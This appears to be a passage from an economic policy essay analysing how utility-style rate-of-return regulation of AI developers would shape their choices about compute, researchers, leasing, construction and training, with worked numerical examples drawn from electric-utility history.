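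The American Economic Liberties Project would replace the financial models with an auction. Under its model law, a utility that issues new shares must find buyers through competitive bidding, and the regulator must take the result into account. This might suit AI developers better than electric utilities, because they raise new money so often. But bidders would need to know how the regulator would treat losses. Otherwise, their bids would also reflect the risk of not knowing.

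If the allowed return turned out to be below the cost of capital, the developer would stop replacing its chips. An electric utility in this position keeps most of its network for a decade or more, but a developer would write off its current chips within five years. Capacity would soon run short, and the company could argue in court that the return was too low to attract capital.

Something like this may have happened to electric utilities. Eastman found that, measured from share prices, both their allowed and actual returns fell below the cost of capital after 1979. Measured from returns on book equity, the same utilities mostly earned more than their cost of capital throughout the period. If two reasonable measures can give opposite results for firms with decades of accounts, a regulator could easily misjudge whether an AI developer's return is above or below its cost of capital.

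American commissions seem to have allowed utilities too high a return in recent decades. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected about 3,600 rate cases, covering all the significant ones for every investor-owned electric and gas utility from 1980 to 2022, and compared the allowed return on equity with the return given by the capital asset pricing model. With their preferred assumptions, the allowed return was generally 2 to 5 percentage points too high over the past three decades. Assumptions that favor the utilities reduce the gap to between 0.5 and 2 points. British regulators, who also have to attract investors, allowed returns up to 4 points lower than American regulators did.

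These gaps are for equity only. A utility that is half funded by debt and earns 4 percentage points too much on its equity earns 2 points too much on its whole rate base, so the two-point gap in the worked examples represents a rather generous American commission. For a developer with little debt, an error in estimating the cost of equity would change the return on the rate base by almost the same amount.

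Part of the explanation is that the models used to estimate the cost of equity leave much room for choice. RMI, an energy research group, argues that several flawed assumptions can each add hundreds of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to the estimate. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that commissions tend to round the allowed return to whole numbers, and that they approve about 0.3 percentage points less when a case is fully litigated instead of settled. An AI developer could afford the best experts in a dispute, and the regulator would have few comparable companies to check their evidence against.

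The same researchers followed each utility over time and found that a gap one percentage point wider was associated with 3% to 4% more capital. In a later version of the paper, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) give a range of 2% to 4%. At electric utilities, the growth seems to have come mainly from local distribution grids. The wider gap may not have caused the growth, since a utility that needs to build a lot may also push harder for a high return. The researchers estimate the total excess cost to consumers at about $7 billion a year, most of it from the excess return itself and only a modest part from the extra capital.

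This result fits the common complaint about utilities better than it fits the Averch–Johnson model. In the model, a wider gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital means less capital, because a firm with a higher allowed return stops expanding sooner. The two can be reconciled if the commission, rather than demand, limits a utility's rate base. Few households disconnect when a utility adds a substation, so the utility can keep building as long as the commission approves, and a wider gap gives it more reason to argue for each project. Customers of an AI developer can cut back more easily, so the model's prediction is somewhat more plausible for AI than for electricity.

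### Whether compute can replace other inputs

The cap makes the firm act as if capital were cheaper than it is, but this distorts the mix of inputs only if the firm can vary it. Economists measure how readily a firm can substitute one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a cost-minimizing firm to use 2% more compute per worker. If σ is zero, the firm must use the inputs in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

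In the earlier example with long-lived assets, σ was 1. The firm acted as if compute cost 21% less than it did, so it used 26% too much compute per researcher. With the same discount, the excess would be about 82% if σ were 2.58, and there would be none if σ were zero.

The figure of 2.58 is an estimate for real AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest combination of research compute and staff, and then estimated

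ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Over the decade, the price of computation fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs. This pattern implies that compute and labor substitute for each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu's other estimate supports the opposite conclusion. As the largest models grow, a lab needs larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so this estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used for training. Although compute became cheaper, each experiment needed so much more of it that the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Wages still fell as a share of costs, so the labs were spending relatively more on the input whose price was rising faster. This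 implies that labs need experiments and researchers together and cannot substitute one for the other. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the theory does not allow negative values.

Both estimates use little data. The researchers had one report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and from it they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate also has a problem, because adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw computation were the right measure.

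The Averch–Johnson effect could therefore range from no distortion in the mix of inputs to a very large one. Regulation could still do harm if σ were close to zero, because a capped monopolist could expand its output and would need more compute to do so. A σ that low would also bring the developer closer to the rigid technology described earlier, in which idle or overpriced chips can become profitable.

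A more recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), does not narrow the range. It models how AI labor, which compute supplies, can take over research tasks from people. It assumes that the tasks are complements, so the ones only humans can do hold back the rest, and that the share of human-only tasks shrinks as the technology improves. It deliberately leaves out whether a shortage of compute for experiments would slow progress, and cites Whitfill and Wu on that possibility.

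The choice of inputs looks different once AI systems do the research. Whitfill and Wu's data treat all research labor through 2024 as human, but they also give a formula for what comes after:

Research labor = human researchers + (algorithm quality × inference compute) ÷ c

Inference compute is the compute used to run existing models, and c is the amount needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. In the formula, an AI researcher is a perfect substitute for a human one.

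If a regulated developer could put its chips in the rate base, it would earn a return on its AI researchers and none on its human ones. At the discount in the earlier example, it would replace an employee who costs $1 million a year with compute that truly costs up to $1.26 million. Because the two are perfect substitutes, even a small discount could tip a whole department from people to chips. The Averch–Johnson bias could be stronger during this changeover than it has ever been at an electric utility. (The example assumes that capital lasts 40 years. The discount is proportionally smaller for chips.)

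Once a developer has few employees left and spends nearly everything on compute, the cap cannot shift its spending much further toward compute. The cap also discounts the chips that run experiments just as much as the chips that run AI researchers, so it doesn't distort the choice between them. Suppose both inputs in the earlier example are compute, each with a true cost of 10.5 cents per dollar a year. An unregulated monopolist earns 10.6%. A 10% cap makes it expand its compute by 28% and cut its prices by about 5%, but it still produces its output at the lowest cost. Regulation would therefore lead to more compute without overbuilding in the Averch–Johnson sense. That efficiency would do little to reassure someone who worries mainly about the risks of large AI systems.

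### How regulatory lag weakens the bias

The model assumes that the regulator holds the firm to its cap at every moment. In practice, a firm keeps its savings until the next review, and the cases collected by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis lasted a little over three years on average. During this regulatory lag, the firm has the same reason as any other company to choose the cheapest inputs.

Elizabeth Bailey and Roger Coleman added the lag to the Averch–Johnson model in 1971. A firm that uses too much capital gives up profit until the next review, when the regulator raises its allowance. The longer the wait, the less attractive this is. In the earlier example, the firm's surplus $22 billion of compute cost it $250 million a year and let it earn about $440 million a year more under the cap. If the costs start at once, the gain starts only after a review, and the discount rate is 8%, the surplus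 compute is worthwhile unless the wait exceeds about 13 years. A lag of three years would weaken the bias in this example but not remove it.

Lag also affects when a developer buys. Suppose reviews come every three years and a developer spends $100 million on chips the day after a review. By the next one, it will have written off $60 million and incurred $19 million in capital costs. Since prices do not change between reviews, the chips have to earn that $79 million through extra sales or savings elsewhere.

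If the developer buys the same chips the day before a review, the regulator may include them at full value. The developer then collects $30 million a year for them through its prices, $20 million for depreciation and $10 million for the return. Over three years it collects $90 million against costs of $79 million. This surplus is more than twice what it would earn if the regulator recalculated every year. The regulator could prevent this by using the average rate base it expects over the whole period, but then it would have to forecast the developer's purchases.

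Lag matters most when costs change quickly. Suppose a regulator sets a price of $10 per million tokens, which exactly covers the developer's costs and its allowed return, and better chips and algorithms then halve the cost each year. After three years a million tokens cost $1.25, and the developer keeps the other $8.75. Because it is earning far more than the allowed return, the cap doesn't affect its choice of inputs, and it has every reason to use compute sparingly. Its customers, however, are paying eight times what the service costs.

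A regulator could in principle call a new review as soon as this happened. But Paul Joskow argued in 1974 that American commissions cared less about the exact return than about avoiding the complaints that follow a price increase. In the 1950s and 1960s, when the cost of electricity was falling, a utility that did not ask for higher prices could usually keep whatever it earned. Commissions became busy only when inflation drove costs up and utilities started asking for increases.

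Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found a similar pattern in later data. Utilities went longer between reviews when their existing return was favorable and asked for new ones sooner when it was not, so allowed returns rose quickly when interest rates rose and came down slowly when they fell. An AI developer would have the same reason to delay a review while its costs were falling and to ask for one when they rose. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and a company whose prices were set by a regulator would have asked to raise them at once.

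To pass falling costs on to customers, a regulator could review prices every few months or update them automatically with a formula. Many commissions already do this for fuel, though rarely for the cost of capital. But frequent updates bring the firm closer to the conditions of the Averch–Johnson model, because it loses its savings almost as soon as it makes them. New products would also complicate the reviews. Anthropic introduced some of its price reductions along with new versions of its models, and if each new version needed its own regulated price, a developer could influence the timing of reviews by choosing when to launch.

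### How far the doubts about utilities apply to AI

Economists have tested utilities for the Averch–Johnson effect since the early 1970s without reaching agreement. Stephen Law reviewed 192 articles in 2014 and was skeptical that the effect matters much in practice. Joskow, who has studied utility regulation for five decades, has long considered the evidence weak and thinks no real regulator behaves as the model assumes.

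Some of the tests were also flawed because most researchers did not know what return each commission had allowed, so they used the return the utility actually earned. Eastman showed that the two diverged for years, which biases the estimates. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis had data on the allowed returns, and they present their result as new evidence for the effect, but they describe the distortion of investment as a second-order problem for consumers.

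Some of the skepticism comes from the technology of networks. Once engineers have chosen the route and pressure of a gas pipeline, the company cannot deliver the same gas with half the pipe and more employees. Distorting the price of capital has little effect in an industry with almost no choice of inputs, so finding no effect there is weak evidence about an industry with more choice. AI developers seem to have more choice, at least when they decide whether a person or a model should do a task, or whether to make existing chips more efficient or buy new ones. Doubts based on fixed technology therefore apply only partly to AI developers. They apply best to frontier research, if experiments there are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests.

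The doubts about regulators' behavior apply more fully to AI developers. Slow reviews, a preference for stable prices and uncertainty about the cost of capital are mostly not specific to utilities, and these problems would probably be worse with an AI developer. If a commission could not keep up with falling costs, the developer would have high profits and a fairly efficient mix of inputs, rather than the excess capital that Averch and Johnson described.

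## Which compute would enter the rate base

The examples so far assume that compute enters the rate base at its purchase price as soon as the developer buys it. A commission would first have to decide which spending counts as invested capital, what value to give it and when it starts to earn a return. The developer makes its two-point margin only on spending that qualifies, so these decisions would influence what it buys, whom it buys from and how early it builds.

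### Owned and rented compute

If a developer buys $1 billion of accelerators and writes them off over five years, over those five years it collects $60 million more than its investors require. If a cloud company buys the same chips and rents them to the developer, the rent is an operating cost, which the developer passes on to customers. It earns no return on that cost, even if renting is cheaper.

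Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). By the end of June, it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has agreements for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

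OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses at one of its largest planned sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In June, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described a pivot from building compute to renting it. Two months later, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI had leased a campus. Google, by contrast, owns data centers, designs its own accelerators and rents some of them to Anthropic.

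Traditional utility rules would leave a company like Anthropic almost no profit. If it owned $2 billion of equipment, a 10% return would be $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its annualized third-quarter 2026 revenue. The easiest way to earn more would be to buy the compute it now rents. That would move chips from the cloud companies' books to Anthropic's without increasing the total number of chips, so a growing rate base would not by itself indicate overbuilding.

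A commission would also have to decide whether leased compute counts as owned. Under the Anthropic Direct program, partners find the land and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Because the chips are written off over five years in the accounts, a five-year lease is close to a purchase on credit. Anthropic would earn nothing on the leased machines if the commission treated the leases as rent, but $2.5 billion above its cost of capital in the first year if the commission treated them as purchases and they all began together.

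Anthropic expects the program to bring long-term economic advantages and make it less dependent on suppliers that are also its competitors. These reasons apply even though Anthropic earns no regulated return, so a commission could not assume that a developer was padding its rate base whenever it chose dedicated capacity over the cloud.

### How electric utilities chose between servers and the cloud

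Electric utilities have already faced a small version of this choice. A utility could install a billing system on its own servers or subscribe to a vendor's cloud service, and commissions usually treated the first as capital and the second as an operating cost. *The Power of Accounting* (Brockbank, Ha and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 152 American utilities in which 58% said they had invested in their own software because cloud services earned no return. The vendor Clean Power Research told Utility Dive (2016) that some utilities had turned down its cloud product for this reason, then came back for it when their in-house projects failed. The consultant Jill Feblowitz estimated that a cloud vendor would have to halve its typical charge of $1 per customer per month to make up for what a utility gained by owning the system.

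On 16 November 2016, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents the state commissions, adopted a nonbinding resolution encouraging states to consider similar accounting for both kinds of software, so that both could earn a return (*2016 Annual Meeting Resolutions*, 2016). NARUC's outgoing president, Travis Kavulla, told Utility Dive that the existing rules could lead utilities to choose the less efficient and less reliable option.

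New York had already acted in May 2016, when its commission confirmed that a utility could prepay a software lease, typically for three to five years, and earn a return on the unused part (Girouard 2019, *Making Cloud Computing and Other Services Pay for Utilities and Customers*). Illinois tried to go further. After almost three years of negotiation, its commission's staff and the utilities agreed on a rule that would have treated 80% of cloud spending as capital. The commissioners rejected it three to two, partly because legislators worried about customers' bills, according to Utility Dive. Greentech Media's *Utility Cloud Computing’s Capex Problem* reports that the rule would have been the first general one of its kind in the country. Elsewhere, utilities had to argue each case separately.

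Accounting standards did more to change practice. In 2018 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, let companies capitalize the cost of setting up a cloud service, but not the subscription. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whose accounting system most state commissions follow, adopted the same treatment in December 2019. Wisconsin's commission cited FERC's decision when it approved such spending, and Mississippi's cited the general accounting rules.

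Brockbank and colleagues examined 174 rate cases at 71 utilities and found that mentions of cloud computing rose sharply in 2018. They also compared 41 utilities that appeared to have approval to put cloud costs in the rate base with 15 that had never asked. The first group's recorded cloud spending rose from about $3 million in 2017 to $82 million in 2022, while the second group recorded none in any year.

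The zero may reflect how the researchers measured spending. They counted only spending recorded as a regulatory asset, an accounting category that a utility can use once its commission allows it to recover the cost later. Utilities without approval may have bought cloud services and recorded them as expenses, so some of the increase could be relabeled spending. The operating results are harder to explain by relabeling. The average length of outages fell by 46 to 55 minutes at the utilities with approval, relative to the others, and fines for violating reliability and security standards also fell. However, the number of outages did not change significantly, and the researchers identified approvals by searching rate cases for two phrases.

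Together, the survey, the vendors' accounts and this study make it fairly likely that the accounting rules influenced the utilities' choices. The amounts were tiny, about $2 million per utility in 2022 among those reporting any. The same rules would matter much more to an AI developer, since compute and infrastructure costs equalled 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

### Whether equal treatment would help

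Letting rented compute earn a return would remove the developer's reason to own chips it could rent more cheaply. This approach would work best for prepaid contracts, because the developer's investors would have money tied up. If the developer paid monthly, its customers would repay the cost almost immediately, so a return would be little more than a bonus on top of the profit already in the cloud company's price. Danny Kermode, an accountant at Washington state's commission, told Utility Dive that turning short-term operating costs into long-term assets was incorrect accounting. He would have allowed a return only on the working capital that a utility needs to pay its bills.

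Even if prepaid cloud contracts entered the rate base, a developer might still favor buying chips because they would earn a return for longer. Spending $3 billion on chips would earn it $180 million above its cost of capital over five years, while spending the same amount on a three-year cloud contract would earn $120 million over three. Girouard also points out that a service offering large savings needs less prepayment, which leaves the utility with a smaller rate base and less profit. A developer that had paid for three years in advance would also find it hard to hand back chips when better ones arrived, and being able to do so is one of the main attractions of renting.

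The Illinois attorney general's office doubted that any new incentive was necessary. Its utilities counsel, Susan Satter, argued that commissions should ask whether a utility that ignores a cheaper cloud service is being prudent. That test is reasonable for a billing system, because a commission can compare it with those of dozens of similar utilities. The test would be harder to apply to a single AI developer, because the commission would have to compare a private contract for thousands of chips with rental prices that may change before the hearing ends.

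Equal treatment could also make the broader Averch–Johnson problem worse. If all compute earned a return, the inputs that earned no profit would be mostly people and electricity. The developer would no longer favor owned chips over rented ones, but it would have a stronger reason to use either in place of researchers. British energy regulators use a more thorough solution called totex (total expenditure), which adds a fixed share of a network company's total spending to its regulated assets, whether the money goes to cables or to salaries. Applied to an AI developer, totex would remove most of the reason to prefer chips to people, although the developer could still gain by spending more on everything. A commission that wanted less spending would have to reward savings, for instance by letting the developer keep them until the next review.

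### A higher price for the same chips

A chip's purchase price also affects the rate base. If a supplier raises the price of an accelerator from $30,000 to $36,000, a regulated developer that can pass the cost on collects the extra $6,000 from customers over five years, plus a return $360 above its cost of capital. It would therefore have a slight financial reason to prefer the higher price. An unregulated developer would lose up to $6,000 on the same chip.

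Fred Westfield's 1965 article *Regulation and Conspiracy* made an argument of this kind after a large price-fixing scandal. In 1961 a federal court had fined General Electric, Westinghouse and 27 other manufacturers for fixing the prices of electrical equipment such as generators and transformers. Electric utilities were among the main victims, but by Westfield's reasoning they might not have objected to being overcharged. The complaint that helped start the investigation came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer with no shareholders who could profit from the overcharges. But private utilities did sue for damages once the conspiracy was public, so they were not indifferent to the overcharges.

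In *Behavior of a Vertically Integrated Firm Subject to Dual Regulatory Constraints*, Oliver (1979) confirms that the firm in the basic Averch–Johnson model seeks the lowest possible price for its equipment, and identifies Westfield's case as one where the regulator values equipment at replacement cost. Suppose a developer bought a million chips for $30,000 each. The commission allows it to earn $3 billion a year on them, and its investors require $2.4 billion. If the supplier then raises its price to $36,000 and the commission revalues every chip, the developer may earn $3.6 billion, which doubles its margin from $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion without any new purchase.

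American commissions have mostly used original cost since the Hope case. Under original cost, the developer gains from paying more for compute only if its customers will bear the higher rates that result. Westfield's problem is smaller for AI because AI customers can cut back more easily than households, though a monopoly charter would partly restore it.

Even then, the gain of $360 on a $6,000 overcharge is too small for a developer to seek out expensive chips. The greater risk is that it stops bargaining over prices. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs used in AI, and if its largest customers no longer lose money when its prices rise, it can charge more. Competitive bidding would help only where another company makes a suitable chip. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it could make these suppliers compete on price if it still had a reason to.

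### Buying from an affiliate

The incentive is much stronger when one company owns both the buyer and the seller. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System included the local telephone companies, whose rates the commissions set, and Western Electric, which made nearly all their equipment. The commissions had no direct control over Western Electric's prices, so Western Electric could profit from an overcharge, and the local companies could then include it in their rate bases.

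In *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Company* (1930), the Supreme Court held that Illinois Bell could not justify the prices it paid Western Electric just by showing that other manufacturers charged more. The lower court also had to examine what Western Electric earned on the sales. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, arguing in part that high equipment prices increased the investment on which the telephone companies earned a return. A 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, and the two remained tied to the local companies until the breakup of the Bell System in 1984. It was hard to establish whether Western Electric overcharged, partly because other manufacturers sold so little to the Bell companies.

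If Google's AI business became a regulated utility and bought its accelerators from an unregulated part of Google, the same problem would arise. Suppose a chip is worth $30,000 and the utility pays $36,000. The extra $6,000 stays within Google, and over five years customers repay it plus $1,800 of allowed return. Google as a whole gains $7,800 without providing any more computing. A developer that paid the same overcharge to Nvidia would gain only $360.

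A commission might require the affiliate to charge its own utility no more than it charges other customers. Oliver modeled this rule for Canadian telephone companies that also owned equipment makers. He found that it generally left the utility with a strong incentive to combine with its supplier, and gave the supplier a reason to raise its price to outside customers. In AI, those customers would include Google's competitors, such as Anthropic, which uses Google's chips. A rule meant to protect the customers of Google's AI service could therefore raise a rival's costs.

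A better rule would allow only the lower of the affiliate's cost and the market price, as many American commissions already do for purchases from affiliates. The commission would still have to work out the cost of an in-house chip, including a share of the research behind it. A supplier can also own only part of a developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold stakes in Anthropic and supply it with compute. Each keeps all the profit on its sales to Anthropic but bears only part of any loss that high prices cause Anthropic.

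### Unfinished sites

A new data center costs money for years before it serves anyone. Utility accountants call this spending construction work in progress. Commissions can either include it in the rate base immediately, so that customers pay a return while the company builds, or keep it out until the site opens and let the company add its financing costs to the value of the asset. The second treatment is called the allowance for funds used during construction.

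Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on buildings at the start of each of two years, and the allowed return is 10% under either treatment.

| $ billion | Return paid during construction | Financing cost added to the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay in year 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Customers pay in year 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Rate base when the site opens | 10 | 11.55 |
| Return in the first year of service | 1.0 | 1.16 |
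| Already paid by customers if the company cancels after year 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If everything goes to plan, waiting is better for the developer. It earns its two-point margin on an additional $1.55 billion that customers repay over 40 years. At a discount rate of 8%, that makes waiting worth about $280 million more to investors, as of the day the site opens. But the developer has to raise all the cash in the meantime, and investors may lose it if the project fails. A company with large losses and huge commitments would probably prefer to collect early.

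Early payment also weakens the pressure to finish a project or to stop it. South Carolina let an electric utility charge customers for two nuclear reactors while it was building them. The owners abandoned the project in 2017, after customers had paid about $2 billion for reactors that never produced any power.

The choice would matter for AI because data center buildings come before the chips. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Global Data Center Hub, describes securing data center capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". A regulated developer with $40 billion of its own sites under construction could collect $4 billion a year before any of them ran a model. That would give it a financial reason to start more sites than it expected to fill, and the empty buildings would then be a strong argument for approving chips to put in them.

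Accelerator chips take little time to install, but they may sit unused until electricity is available. If $10 billion of chips sat in storage for a year and the commission let financing costs accumulate at 10%, the chips would enter the rate base at $11 billion, although newer chips would probably have made them worth less than $10 billion by then. A commission could avoid this by allowing financing costs only on buildings and power equipment. The developer would then bear the cost of ordering chips too early.

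### Trained models

Training a model takes chips, electricity and researchers' time, and produces a file of numbers that the developer can use for months or years. Suppose a training run costs $4 billion. If the regulator treats it as an expense, customers pay $4 billion that year and the developer earns no return on it. If the regulator treats the model as a capital asset with a two-year life, customers pay $2.4 billion in the first year and $2.2 billion in the second, and the developer earns $120 million more than its cost of capital over the two years.

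American utility accounting has a place for an asset like a trained model. FERC has traditionally treated software on a utility's own servers as an intangible asset in the rate base. *Accounting and Reporting Treatment of Certain Renewable Energy Assets* (2023) added separate accounts for computer hardware and software. A utility that spent millions developing a program to forecast storms could therefore expect to earn a return on part of the cost, and a trained model is more like that program than like a year's electricity.

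The rules on which software costs qualify are less favorable. Under a standard issued in 2025, a company capitalizes its spending on software for its own use once management has committed the money and the company will probably complete the software and use it as intended. Novel or unproven features make that harder to establish until testing resolves the doubts about them. A developer that trains a much larger model than before usually cannot be sure what the model will be able to do, so most of the cost would probably count as research, which American companies expense. The cost of retraining an existing model on newer data by a familiar method would be more likely to qualify.

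A commission could ignore this distinction. As Kermode told Utility Dive, general accounting rules do not bind regulators. Brockbank and colleagues give the example of storm damage, which an ordinary company must expense but a utility can record as an asset if its commission lets it recover the cost from customers over several years.

If the commission did capitalize training runs, it would first have to keep customers from paying for the same depreciation twice. A developer that owns its cluster already recovers the chips' depreciation from customers as a yearly expense, so it would have to move the depreciation for the months of training into the cost of the model. The developer would also earn a return on the salaries and electricity that went into training, which would reduce the bias toward compute within a training run. Rent for chips used in training would enter the rate base too,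 so a developer that rented its whole cluster could earn a full return on that rent but nothing on the rent for serving customers.

That would favor training new models over getting more out of existing ones. Someone who worries mainly about what the largest models can do would have good reason to oppose it, since the bonus would grow with the size of the training run. Expensing is the safer default, but it would make this year's customers pay the whole $4 billion for a model that next year's customers also use. The commission could instead spread the payments over two years and allow a return of only 8% on the unpaid part, which would cover the financing and leave no margin.

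### Approval before construction

The developer's incentive to build matters less if it needs permission. In states with traditional electric utilities, a company that wants to build a power plant generally applies for a certificate of public convenience and necessity, often called a certificate of need. The state's utility commission hears testimony from the utility and from opponents, and compares the project with a resource plan that forecasts demand decades ahead, according to Tech Policy Press. Once the commission approves the project, the utility can expect to recover the cost through its rates, subject to later reviews.

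A developer could then build no more than the commission approved, whatever its margin. But it would have a strong reason to forecast high demand, because the forecast would determine what it could build. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026), whose members are large buyers of electricity, makes this complaint about monopoly electric companies and argues that they invest with comparatively little risk because their customers pay for any bad investment.

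The association's main example is AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility. In March 2023 the company stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio, and the blocked requests grew to about 30 gigawatts, roughly three times New York City's peak demand. On 9 July 2025 the state's utility commission ordered special terms for data centers (PUCO, 2025). According to Knowledge Problem, a data center of 25 megawatts or more must now sign a 12-year contract and pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. Before signing, it must pay a nonrefundable fee for an engineering study. The table shows how the figures changed. The September 2025 row comes from AEP (2025), and the first and last rows come from *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026).

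| Date | Data center demand | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new terms | Requests that the company had put on hold | About 30 |
| September 2025 | All projects in the queue | 38 |
| September 2025 | Projects that had paid for a study | 13.0 |
| September 2025 | The same projects, counted at 85% | 11.1 |
| February 2026 | Remaining demand reported by the company | 5.6 |

More than half of the 30 gigawatts disappeared when applicants had to pay for a study and could see the contract that would follow. AEP Ohio may never have planned to build for all 30. The manufacturers' president says in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Evans, 2026) that the company used the figure only in its statements to the media, never as a planning forecast. Some of the developers who dropped out may have had real plans but disliked a 12-year commitment.

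The manufacturers also consider the lower figure inflated. Utility Dive reports that AEP Ohio calculated its forecast by multiplying the load under study by the minimum share that customers must pay for. The new terms raised that share from 60% to 85%, which added more than 3 gigawatts to the forecast without any new customers. The company says it is changing its forecasts to include only signed contracts.

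A commission reviewing AI clusters should give little weight to demand that nobody has agreed to pay for. It could approve a cluster for serving customers once those customers had signed contracts for most of its capacity. The contracts would have to be much shorter than 12 years, because few companies know which AI models they will want even in five. The commission could also approve a site in stages, starting with the building and adding each set of chips only when customers had committed to use it. Tech Policy Press notes that states are developing similar phased approvals for power plants. This approach would suit a developer that already secures buildings before chips.

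Strict tests could make shortages worse. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs, and Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. A hearing that took another year could delay a cluster until the chips in the application were out of date. If the commission approved an amount of computing capacity and a maximum cost instead of a particular chip, the developer could switch to a newer model without applying again.

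Training clusters are harder to assess because they have no outside customers. The developer decides how large the next model should be, and nobody can sign a contract for abilities that do not yet exist. A commission would have only the developer's forecast, much as AEP Ohio had only a list of requests before anyone had to pay. It would need its own experts to judge whether the training run was worth the money. The public-interest standard for a certificate is also broad enough that a legislature could require those experts to consider whether the model would be dangerous.

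## How short chip lives change the incentive

A utility earns a margin on an asset only while the asset is in the rate base. Chips leave the rate base after about five years and buildings after several decades, so on a single purchase of chips, a regulated developer has less reason to overbuild than an electric company does. The short life doesn't weaken the incentive if the developer keeps replacing its fleet, and it can make the mix of compute and researchers worse.

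Suppose everyone knows in advance how long each asset will last, and its value falls evenly to zero over that time. These assumptions leave out the losses when better chips arrive sooner than was assumed in the accounts.

### One purchase and a permanent fleet

If a developer spends $100 on chips, the rate base starts at $100 and falls by $20 a year. If the allowed return is two percentage points above the cost of capital, the developer's margin is $2.00 in the first year, then $1.60, $1.20, $0.80 and $0.40. Discounted at 8%, these payments are worth $5.04 on the day of purchase. A $100 building also earns $2.00 in its first year, but its margin then falls by only 5 cents a year, and its 40 payments are worth $17.55.

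The same calculation works for any life of T years. Payments that cover depreciation and a return of exactly r are worth the purchase price, so the present value of the margin on each dollar is

(s − r)/r × (1 − a/T)

where a is the present value of $1 a year for T years. At 8%, a is 3.99 for five years and 11.92 for 40, which gives 5.0 cents and 17.5 cents.

The reward on chips is only 5 cents, so buying them for the margin would stop being worthwhile if there were a 5% chance that the commission would refuse to pay for them and the developer could not resell them. For the building, that chance would have to reach 15%.

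The comparison changes if the developer replaces its chips as they wear out. The table shows what it takes to keep the rate base at $100 billion if the developer makes equal purchases at the start of each year.

| $ billion a year, except the last row | Chips, 5 years | Buildings, 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Depreciation and return paid by customers | 43.3 | 14.9 |
| Margin above the cost of capital | 2.0 | 2.0 |
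| Customers' payments per dollar of margin | $21.70 | $7.40 |

The developer makes $2 billion a year either way, so a short chip life doesn't reduce the reward for keeping a larger rate base. However, the developer has to spend almost seven times as much each year to maintain it.

If the plant is surplus, customers get nothing for these payments. For each dollar of extra profit, they pay about $22 if the surplus is in chips and about $7 if it is in buildings. An electric company can hide a good deal of unnecessary plant in a monthly bill. But to earn an extra $100 million a year from surplus chips, an AI developer would have to add almost $2.2 billion a year to its customers' bills, and some of those customers would leave.

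Short chip lives also let the commission correct a mistake faster. If it approved no more chips, the $100 billion rate base would drop to $67 billion after one year and $20 billion after three. A rate base of assets that last 40 years would still be $86 billion after three years.

### Why the input mix can get worse

In the earlier example with long-lived assets, the developer used 26% too much compute per researcher. If it owns chips with a five-year life instead, yearly depreciation rises from 2.5% to about 20%, and the true yearly cost of a dollar of compute rises from 10.5 cents to 28. With the same revenue formula, R = A·K^0.4·L^0.4, 60% of revenue again covers depreciation and the allowed return:

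0.6R = 0.30K, so R/K = 0.50 and R_K = 0.4 × 0.50 = 20%

The firm acts as if a dollar of chips cost 20 cents a year when it costs 28. Its ratio of capital to labor is therefore 40% higher than the ratio that minimizes cost (28/20 = 1.40).

| | Long-lived compute | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | 2.5% | 20% |
| True yearly cost of a dollar of compute | 10.5 cents | 28 cents |
| Yearly cost the firm acts on | 8.3 cents | 20 cents |
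| Return without regulation | 13.25% | 22% |
| Capital–labor ratio above the cheapest | 26% | 40% |
| Compute, compared with an unregulated monopolist's | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| Cost above the cheapest mix | 0.7% | 1.4% |

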